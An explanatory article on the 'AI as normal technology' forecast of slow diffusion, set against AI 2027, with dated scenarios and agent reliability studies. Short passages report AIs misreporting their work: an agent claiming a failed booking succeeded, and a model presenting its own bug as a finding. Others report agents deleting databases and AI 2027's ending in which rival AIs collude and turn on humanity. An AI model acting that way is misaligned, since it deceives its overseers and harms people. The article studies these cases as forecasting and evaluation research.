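# "AI as Normal Technology" as a Future Scenario: Slow Diffusion, Its Evidence and Its Critics

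## The two forecasts and the scenario that was never written

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change the world profoundly but over decades, roughly as electricity did, because people and organisations need that long to learn how to use it. The phrase is the title of an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025. Twelve days earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates in which AI overtakes people at every task within about two and a half years. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the two texts as opposites ever since. By October 2026, the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show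 was introducing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as "extremely influential" (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026).

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They reject treating AI as something like a new species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more able than people at nearly everything). The title "AI as Normal Technology" has misled enough readers that they returned to it in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote there that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have made plain what they were arguing against. "Normal" also does not mean calm or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor think chatbots have already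 produced similar surprises, such as the spread of AI companions.

The statement that AI is normal technology combines a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind is inaccurate and not very useful for understanding its effects on society. The prediction is that this will stay true for the foreseeable future, with large economic and social effects arriving over decades. The prescription is that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough. A reader can accept some of these claims without the others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that the economic ones have found a more receptive audience, particularly among people who manage AI projects in industry.

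The essay has four parts. The first is about speed, the second about how people and machines would divide the work in a world with far more advanced AI, and the third about accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). In the last part, on policy, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning a general capacity to absorb shocks, over attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They call the essay's position a worldview and say it describes what they see as the median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it.

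### From invention to diffusion

Most of the argument about speed depends on a sequence of four stages, which Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law. Invention is when a developer trains a new language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Innovation is when a company uses the model to power a better legal research tool. Adoption is a law firm's decision to use the tool. Diffusion, the last and longest stage, is when law firms in general come to use such tools routinely and change how they work to benefit from them.

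At each stage Narayanan and Kapoor see a speed limit, a constraint that better models alone do not remove. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, set out how one would measure progress at each stage and what holds it back. (The slides call the final stage "adaptation".)

| Stage | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
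| Innovation | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

An advance in the first row can therefore leave the last row unchanged for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that, because benefits and harms appear when people put AI to use, individuals, companies and governments have many places to intervene between the laboratory and the world, and need worry less about how fast the laboratories move. Their view does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which they found odd because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By the same reasoning, they wrote,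 a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

### AI 2027 and the reply to the essay

*AI 2027* starts from the opposite end of the chain, with a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI chiefly to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the text to make it more engaging; together they form the core of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By early 2026 OpenBrain's models speed up its progress on algorithms by 50 per cent, and the model it is training in January 2027 can triple the pace. Over the rest of that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. China steals the leading American model and an arms race follows, with machines running most of the economy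 by about 2029, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, American and Chinese AIs that were supposed to guard against each other strike a bargain, and the machines turn on humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, which the group wrote second because it also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, people survive and AI stays under control. In Alexander's summary, even a future with well-behaved AI is hardly cheerful, because power passes by default to fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials.

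Later in 2025 the AI Futures Project answered the essay directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six theses: that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists; that strict speed limits apply to AI progress; that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible; that controlling AI systems is enough to manage the risk, even without alignment (training them to share human aims); that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority; and that no one needs to prepare for dangers that are not yet close. All six objections rest on the expectation that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, making today's estimates of what it cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most of this does not address their argument. In their view, many of the limits on AI lie in the institutions that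 have to adopt it, and an AI system cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

The two sides are on good terms. The AI Futures Project describes its opponents as perhaps 75 per cent allies, and in November 2025 members of both teams signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They disagree about when strong AGI will arrive and whether laboratories can build it without long experience of the outside world.

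### Why there is no scenario for 2035

The introduction to *AI 2027* invites readers to write competing scenarios and promises prizes for the best. Narayanan and Kapoor have not written one. In the September 2025 guide, they write that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When the team then asks about 2035, 2045 or any other year, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer, on the ground that such scenario-writing is "only a meaningful activity within" the team's worldview.

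The remark follows from the chain, even if it sounds evasive. Someone who thinks capability drives everything else can forecast the state of the world by extending the capability curve. If the effects depend on what employers, courts and voters decide, there is no such curve to extend, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They also have some evidence that forecasting social effects is difficult. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years to 2026. They write that its predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", while those about society pointed in the wrong direction overall, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Alexander admires the forecast much more, but his list of its misses includes a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came.

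The original essay gives another reason for not forecasting further ahead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict computers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the world after advanced AI just as hard to predict, and because they reject a fast takeoff (a leap from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years), they see no need to look that far yet. This is the weakest of their reasons, because there will be time to prepare later only if they are right about the takeoff, which is the point in dispute.

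Critics count the refusal as a defect, first because it makes the forecast hard to check. *AI 2027* says it tells a concrete story partly so that people can judge years later who was right. The AI Futures Project reports that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any given date. It had to guess 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification, and it admitted that it could not tell whether they would accept 25 or 200. The difference matters to policymakers, although the group argues that even the longer delays call for preparation now, much as earlier action on climate change or antibiotic resistance would have spared later generations trouble.

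Another, more basic complaint comes from a reader outside the rival team. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. It is unclear whether that forecast is modest or wild. The comments end with a request that Narayanan paint "a more vivid picture", since people imagine completely different things from the same description.

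Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view. In the joint statement, they accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference that July, Narayanan (2026) likewise defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one brought about by self-improving AI. But these conditions don't describe what 2035 looks like if the view is correct, so an observer in 2030, for example, would have little basis for judging whether diffusion was running ahead of or behind Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations.

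A concrete scenario can be misread. Many people took *AI 2027* as a prediction that everything would happen in 2027, but its authors considered that only the single most likely year, and most had later medians. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case, and in November 2025 the authors added a clarifying note to the scenario. Still, dated forecasts let outsiders track how the forecasters' views change. That same month, the medians of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than in April. A year later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now think that AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable record of dated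 forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s.

Critics on both sides object even to the word "normal". The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, rejects it, seeing no reason why AI should not eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. Watters (2026), a critic of education technology, argues in the November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the word helps make AI's failures and false promises seem ordinary, and that it implies that progress is inevitable and the public has no say in it.

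In the slow-diffusion future that Narayanan and Kapoor's statements imply, models keep improving, but the world of early 2029 still looks basically like that of 2025. Over the following decades, AI spreads through one industry after another, only as fast as firms can reorganize their work around it and lawmakers can adapt the rules. It may eventually take over most of the cognitive tasks that people now do, as engines took over most physical labour, and a growing share of human work then consists of directing and checking AI systems. Growth is gradual, people and institutions stay in charge, and the worst harms resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

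## What the slow-diffusion future looks like year by year

Narayanan and Kapoor have made a few statements with dates attached but have not written a timeline. Forecasters and government offices have described slow AI futures of their own. Together, these sources support a rough calendar up to about 2030. There is less material on later years, and even for the early years hardly anyone has described an ordinary workplace. Details about hospitals, law firms and software teams are therefore inferences from the general argument unless attributed to a named source.

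### The forecasts that both sides signed

Most of the dated statements come from the joint essay in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none, so Carlini drafted a list of agreements instead. Only Narayanan and Kapoor make the first and last forecasts below.

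| Forecast | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 looks much like 2025 | Stated in September 2025 | Not part of the joint essay, but the forecast for 2029 implies it |
| By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system may beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | Accept as possible | Accept as possible |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive before 2029, and early 2029 looks basically like 2025 | Accept | Accepted in November 2025, "only barely" |
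| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Accept, and expect such flaws to last much longer than ten years | Accept, but expect a fix plausibly within five years and probably within ten |
| For at least 50 years, people outperform the best AI in many jobs | Stated | Expect strong AGI, more likely than not, within a decade |

The two camps agree about the benchmarks but disagree about what a high score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests have poor construct validity, meaning that a system can do well on a test without being able to do the job it represents. An AI that solves every problem in SWE-Bench, a collection of real programming tasks, may still be unable to replace a programmer. *AI 2027* accepts that this gap exists but considers it smaller. It treats a few tests, such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, as important evidence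 of how close laboratories are to automating their own research.

The flight example illustrates rare but spectacular failures. A customer who asks a human travel agent for a flight to Paris may get an inconvenient departure time, but will not end up in London. An AI system in 2029 might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. Both camps think AI could perform well on average but still make worse mistakes than any person would, and so may be unfit for work that demands high assurance.

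These forecasts are weaker than they look. The ones about benchmarks and flights only describe what would not surprise the signatories, so they would not be proved wrong if AI booked flights flawlessly in 2029. The forecast for early 2029 is firmer, but it is hard to imagine the *AI 2027* team signing it again, since by late 2026 they expected AI to outdo the best human research teams during 2027. The same passage includes the claim that AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently. Experts at the time thought a major achievement in mathematics was likely, but by a later date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), their median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions.

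### 2025 and 2026, as observed

In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding around half the time. By February 2026 they could do the same with 12-hour tasks, according to measurements by the testing organisation METR that appear in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The times are much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic's Mythos model reached just over three hours by that standard in May 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute was conducting the survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert in that survey expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

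Use also grew quickly. ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The Government Office for Science describes software development and cybersecurity as already transformed.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the work of a present-day software team to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone has checked and will take responsibility for. AI agents have shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. Employment of American software engineers is still rising, though more slowly than it would have without AI. The outer layers are even thicker in law and medicine. AI systems can pass professional exams in both fields, but lawyers still sign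 almost all court filings and doctors almost all prescriptions.

So far, invention has advanced quickly while work has changed much more slowly, as the normal-technology view predicts. But *AI 2027* also expects AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI is near, so the evidence from these two years fits both scenarios.

### 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that 2027 will look like 2025 is about society, and it allows for large advances in the models. Even if the benchmarks saturate that year, they expect few direct effects. In software, this is because agents already do so much of the execution that, in their view, making it instant and perfect would be only a small change. In this scenario, a software team in 2027 therefore looks like a team in 2026 with better agents and more output to review.

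A law firm in that year uses AI routinely for research and first drafts. It lays off few junior lawyers but hires fewer new ones. This matches the pattern in research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, where AI affects employment more through slower hiring than through layoffs. A hospital adds tools one at a time, for writing up consultations or flagging suspicious scans, and each needs its own purchasing, testing and training. National economic growth presumably remains within its usual range.

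The slow-diffusion scenario could also fail in 2027, and the evidence would come from inside the AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If a company reached that point, the deciding and delivering layers would turn out to need less human work than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, in an industry with very few legal barriers to automation. This would not be conclusive, because the company's researchers might take over the deciding and checking. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself in a loop. For slow diffusion to continue, AI research has to keep running into shortages that AI cannot fix by itself. The joint essay gives the lack of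 real-world data as an example.

### 2028 and 2029

Both camps expect people to be doing most of the work in early 2029, but the years before that could still be eventful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the social effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even considering only the spread of capabilities that models already had in 2025.

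In "Slow Burn", the least disruptive of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, a market correction in 2028 wipes out many start-ups, but the large technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. Progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power, reach the limits of current model designs and lack good data on specialised work. They turn from building better models to making products out of the ones they have.

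In the British government's most cautious scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, though a person still has to step in occasionally. It also handles well-known apps and websites "adeptly". That is a more optimistic outcome than AI failing to book a flight, which would surprise neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor their opponents.

Adoption in Slow Burn is concentrated in wealthy, digitally minded firms in finance, technology, professional services and the life sciences. Populist parties campaign against AI, and public hostility discourages some organisations from using it in health care, education and criminal justice. A large commercial law firm is an early adopter, using software for much of the searching and drafting that junior lawyers used to do. A public hospital is more likely to limit AI to paperwork and second opinions. The Government Office for Science expects many office workers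 to manage several agents through the day, checking on them periodically. The economy gets only a minimal boost, and the jobs that disappear are mostly junior and routine.

The Government Office for Science's scenario puts software engineering among the worst-affected occupations, along with customer service and accountancy. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect demand for engineers to hold up and perhaps grow, because people will want much more software once it is cheap.

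The slow-diffusion scenario requires reliability to remain hard to achieve in these years. If by 2028 AI could run everyday errands as dependably as a good travel agent, early 2029 might still look much like 2025, but employers would have lost one of their main reasons to hold back. Slow diffusion would then depend entirely on liability law, habit and public distrust.

### Other slow scenarios for 2030

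Several institutions have published slow or moderate scenarios that end around 2030. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) sets out four paths, two of them slow. It assigns no probabilities, and neither does the Government Office for Science. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* does. Its survey, which closed in February 2026, asked 69 economists, along with AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, how likely they considered slow, moderate and rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, reproduces the wording of the slow option.

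| Slow scenario | What holds AI back | What AI can do in 2030 | The next faster scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "Progress Stalls" | Existing training methods hit a ceiling, or investment collapses | About what it could do in 2025 | AI keeps improving, but slowly |
| OECD, "Progress Slows" | The easy gains are gone | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Professional tasks that take a month |
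| UK, "Slow Burn" | Chips, model design and data; then law, distrust and unreliability | The work of a competent assistant, plus nearly all coding | Similar AI, but cheap, open and widely used |
| Forecasting survey, "slow progress" | Not specified | Good literature reviews, half of day-long freelance coding jobs, unloading dishwashers in some homes | Five-day coding tasks and semi-autonomous laboratories |

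AI progress has already outpaced the slowest of these scenarios. For Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and assumed that AI in 2030 would manage software tasks of about four hours with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's comparable figure had reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the paper came out. By then, the best models were also close to the coding ability described in the survey's slow option.

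A more important difference from the slow-diffusion future is that, in all four scenarios, AI's effects are slow because model progress slows. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots because of the physics of drag. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also puts a new "AI winter" at one end of its five scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require a ceiling on model capability, and none of the institutions has written a scenario in which models improve fast but the effects are still slow. The Government Office for Science comes closest. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges in a list of its scenarios' limitations that high capability could coexist with low adoption if organisational, legal and cultural barriers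 persist.

Two of its faster scenarios illustrate the proponents' point about institutions. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most tasks of a remote office worker, but the outcomes differ because society uses it differently. In the first, social, legal and practical considerations keep people involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In the second, economic pressure pushes people out, and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs by 2030. Both scenarios move faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since even "Augmented Growth" includes an economic boom by 2030.

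The economists in the survey may come closest to the view in "AI as Normal Technology". On average they gave slow progress a probability of 39 per cent, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. They therefore thought it more likely than not that AI would advance well beyond the slow scenario, yet their forecasts for growth and employment in 2030 stayed close to historical trends. Some explained this by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only decades after they spread.

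### 2030 to 2035

The two views become incompatible in the early 2030s. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI in the joint essay all fall in this period, and if strong AGI arrives by then, it would count against the normal-technology view under the test set by that view's proponents.

On the slow path, the models of 2033 are much stronger than those of 2026 but still make occasional baffling mistakes, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor expect to outlast the decade. Organisations now use them differently. A law firm changes its routines to suit AI and charges for more of its work by the case, since hours no longer reflect effort. Its partners begin to worry about who will succeed them, because the firm has hired few juniors for years. In a hospital, AI drafts most letters and discharge plans and sorts test results by urgency, while clinicians make the decisions and carry the liability.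 Both the firm and the hospital may by now have their own software teams. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers already work outside the software industry, and they think that share might grow.

The Government Office for Science describes what may follow its Slow Burn scenario up to 2040. If the obstacles to adoption give way, growth will probably pick up, but more people may also lose their jobs. If the obstacles remain, AI's lasting economic effect could be about as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s. The slow-diffusion future lies between these two outcomes, with the obstacles giving way at different times in different industries.

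This scenario depends on people remaining answerable for what AI does, even when supervision costs more than it appears to be worth. Some commentators think competition will make supervision unaffordable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability law and industry regulation already require much of the necessary supervision, and that society can choose to strengthen both. They think the well-known cases of unsupervised agents deleting company databases made the news because they are unusual. They may be right about 2026, but they also say that the lack of a way to detect a rise in careless, high-stakes use across the economy is among the most critical gaps in the data. An observer in the early 2030s could therefore miss the point at which people stopped being answerable for what AI does.

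### 2035 to 2045

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the software engineer of the future to a crane operator, because AI agents will do most of the mental work and the engineer will mainly supervise and control them. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan summarizes the expected effect on labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." He and Kapoor give no date for this shift, but they expect AI's largest effects to take decades and think the sandwich pattern applies to most knowledge work, so around 2040 is a reasonable guess for lawyers as well as programmers.

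By then a hospital has had time to replace its records system at least once and to hire doctors who trained with AI from the start. Much of its diagnosis and planning starts with a proposal from an AI system. Nursing changes less, because robots have made slower progress in crowded and unpredictable places than in factories. Growth is higher than in the 2020s, but it has risen gradually, without a jump in any single year that would mark AI's arrival.

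The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives this picture some support. In spring 2026 its experts thought AI's most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, and gave this a 35 per cent probability. But they gave the same total probability to larger impacts, with 24 per cent for one on the scale of agriculture and 11 per cent for one on the scale of the rise of humans. Over the previous nine months, the experts' estimates had risen slightly, and those of the highly accurate forecasters on the panel had risen further.

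*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as describing continuous progress over the next few decades to AGI or something very much like it. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this in their joint essay, saying their framework could remain useful if strong AGI came about slowly. By 2045, then, the slow and fast futures might differ less in what machines can do than in how much time people had to get used to it.

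This scenario does depend on progress staying gradual, though. In the Government Office for Science's outlook, developers respond to a slowdown around 2030 by looking for entirely new model designs. If they find one, institutions used to slow progress may be caught off guard. Hospitals and courts would have more time to prepare for such a jump if progress stayed slow for fifteen years, but they would also see less need to prepare.

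### After 2045

Narayanan and Kapoor's only numerical long-range forecast is that for at least 50 years (until about 2075), there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. This could hold even if AI automates most cognitive tasks, provided the remaining work consists largely of controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. They also predict that AI will never greatly outperform well-trained people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

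The economists' slow-progress forecasts for 2050 are also undramatic. The American economy grows by 2 per cent a year, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and labour force participation falls from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.2 per cent, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

The expert panel's forecasts fit this scenario less well here. The panel's demanding definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert put the chance of its happening by 2050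 at 50 per cent and by 2065 at 75 per cent. Multiplying these answers gives a rough overall probability of 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, a decade before Narayanan and Kapoor's 50 years are up.

Their forecast could still hold even in that case. The panel's definition excludes physical jobs, and people may still do up to a tenth of the tasks in each office job. If that tenth consists of deciding what should be done and taking responsibility for the result, people might still be in charge of a hospital or a law firm in 2070, with machines doing nearly everything else.

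## From capable models to dependable products

The capability-reliability gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor call it, limits the speed of innovation. A company can sell a model's ability as a finished product only if the model does the task correctly nearly every time, for customers whose requests the developer never saw. In passages quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog review of their essay, they describe the gap as a major barrier to useful AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own.

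### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The agent's chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent. Raising accuracy to 99.9 per cent per step raises that chance to about 95 per cent, but the developer has to remove nine out of ten errors to get there, and one customer in twenty still gets a bad result. If the task grew to 500 steps, the chance of success would fall back to about 61 per cent.

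| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | under 1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, gives a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. If each task took 50 steps, the model would be getting about 99.4 per cent of steps right and still failing more than a quarter of the tasks.

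The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that an error at step 12 makes an error at step 30 no more likely. In practice, errors probably cluster. An agent that misreads one customer's request will get many later steps wrong, but then complete the next customer's request without error. For a given error rate per step, clustering raises the share of tasks completed without any errors, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

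Error correction makes a bigger difference. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its slips before they do any damage, 99 per cent reliability per step works as well as 99.9 per cent without correction. An agent can also retry. With a 61 per cent chance of finishing a task, it will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 99 per cent of the time, but in all five only about 8 per cent of the time. The higher figure describes the product if somebody can easily recognise a successful attempt and the failed ones have no lasting effects. A programmer can throw away code that fails its tests, but an airline may struggle to recover a refund sent to the wrong customer.

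### Measuring reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what average success rates don't show. Narayanan is also a co-author, so the study comes from proponents of the argument it supports. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and handling files. The other set, from τ-bench, has 26 airline customer-service cases in which the agent can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail at random.

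Their measure of consistency compares an agent's repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes the same 61 tasks out of 100 on every run therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 61 per cent chance at every task scores about 0.05. Both have the same average success rate, but only the first lets a customer learn which tasks to give it.

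Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Most coped well with broken tools, which is encouraging because the simple arithmetic leaves out recovery. Many still had trouble when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall accuracy, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A product needs that ability to hand doubtful cases to a person.

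Three caveats make this result less damning. The overall score deliberately excludes accuracy, so a model that completes many more tasks than its predecessor can be far more useful without scoring much higher. The study also used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been succeeded by stronger ones.

A single success rate can't settle whether a product is good enough. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, but an average treats them alike. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work,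 but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Tests and real work

Even a perfectly consistent agent could score well on a test that doesn't measure the skills its work requires, which is the problem of construct validity. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests recalling and applying memorised knowledge, which language models do very well. It gives much less weight to the practical skills of a working lawyer, which are hard to test on a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

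Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that test designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. The three work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand parts of his own job to AI, which failed every task. By October the group had widened the exercise to five kinds of regular work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's.

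The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements. OpenAI reports higher scores for GPT-6 Astra on standard tests: 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player copes with unfamiliar environments. One of its mistakes at Epoch shows how a model can do well on standard tests and still miss requirements. When it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models. A marker who checked only whether the code ran would have missed the error.

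*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of a second round in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for error correction because an agent cannot repair a mistake it takes for good work.

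A score of 65 per cent does not mean that a task is two-thirds automated, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected every October output or sent it back for revision, leaving a person to find and fix the faults. Automation could also arrive abruptly, task by task, as outputs become good enough to use. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If the two rounds are comparable, moving from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 also raised the top score from 65 to 82 per cent within weeks. However, these results cover only one small organisation's tasks, judged by its own standard of what is good enough.

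Tests on paid freelance work cover a broader sample and show a similar mix of low scores and fast gains. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human graders compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent at least matched the professional rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. The increase took about eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Clients would still have reason to reject about five projects in six. The newer models also ran inside better supporting software, so some of the gain may have come from product-building.

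Even tests built from professional work give different answers about which model is best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and trading. Epoch's graders, by contrast, put Astra well behind Fable 5.2. A firm therefore has to try models on its own work before choosing one, which takes time.

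### The ladder of generality

Better models make products easier to build. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. Programmers once had to write rules for each task. Machine learning let them supply examples instead, and with a language model a plain description is often enough. Building a translation app has become almost trivial. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, surpassed every human chess player with little more than the rules of the game and enough computing power.

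Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no step on the ladder will remove the need for product-building in important tasks where developers can't easily simulate the conditions and mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project quotes their three main cases at length to dispute them.

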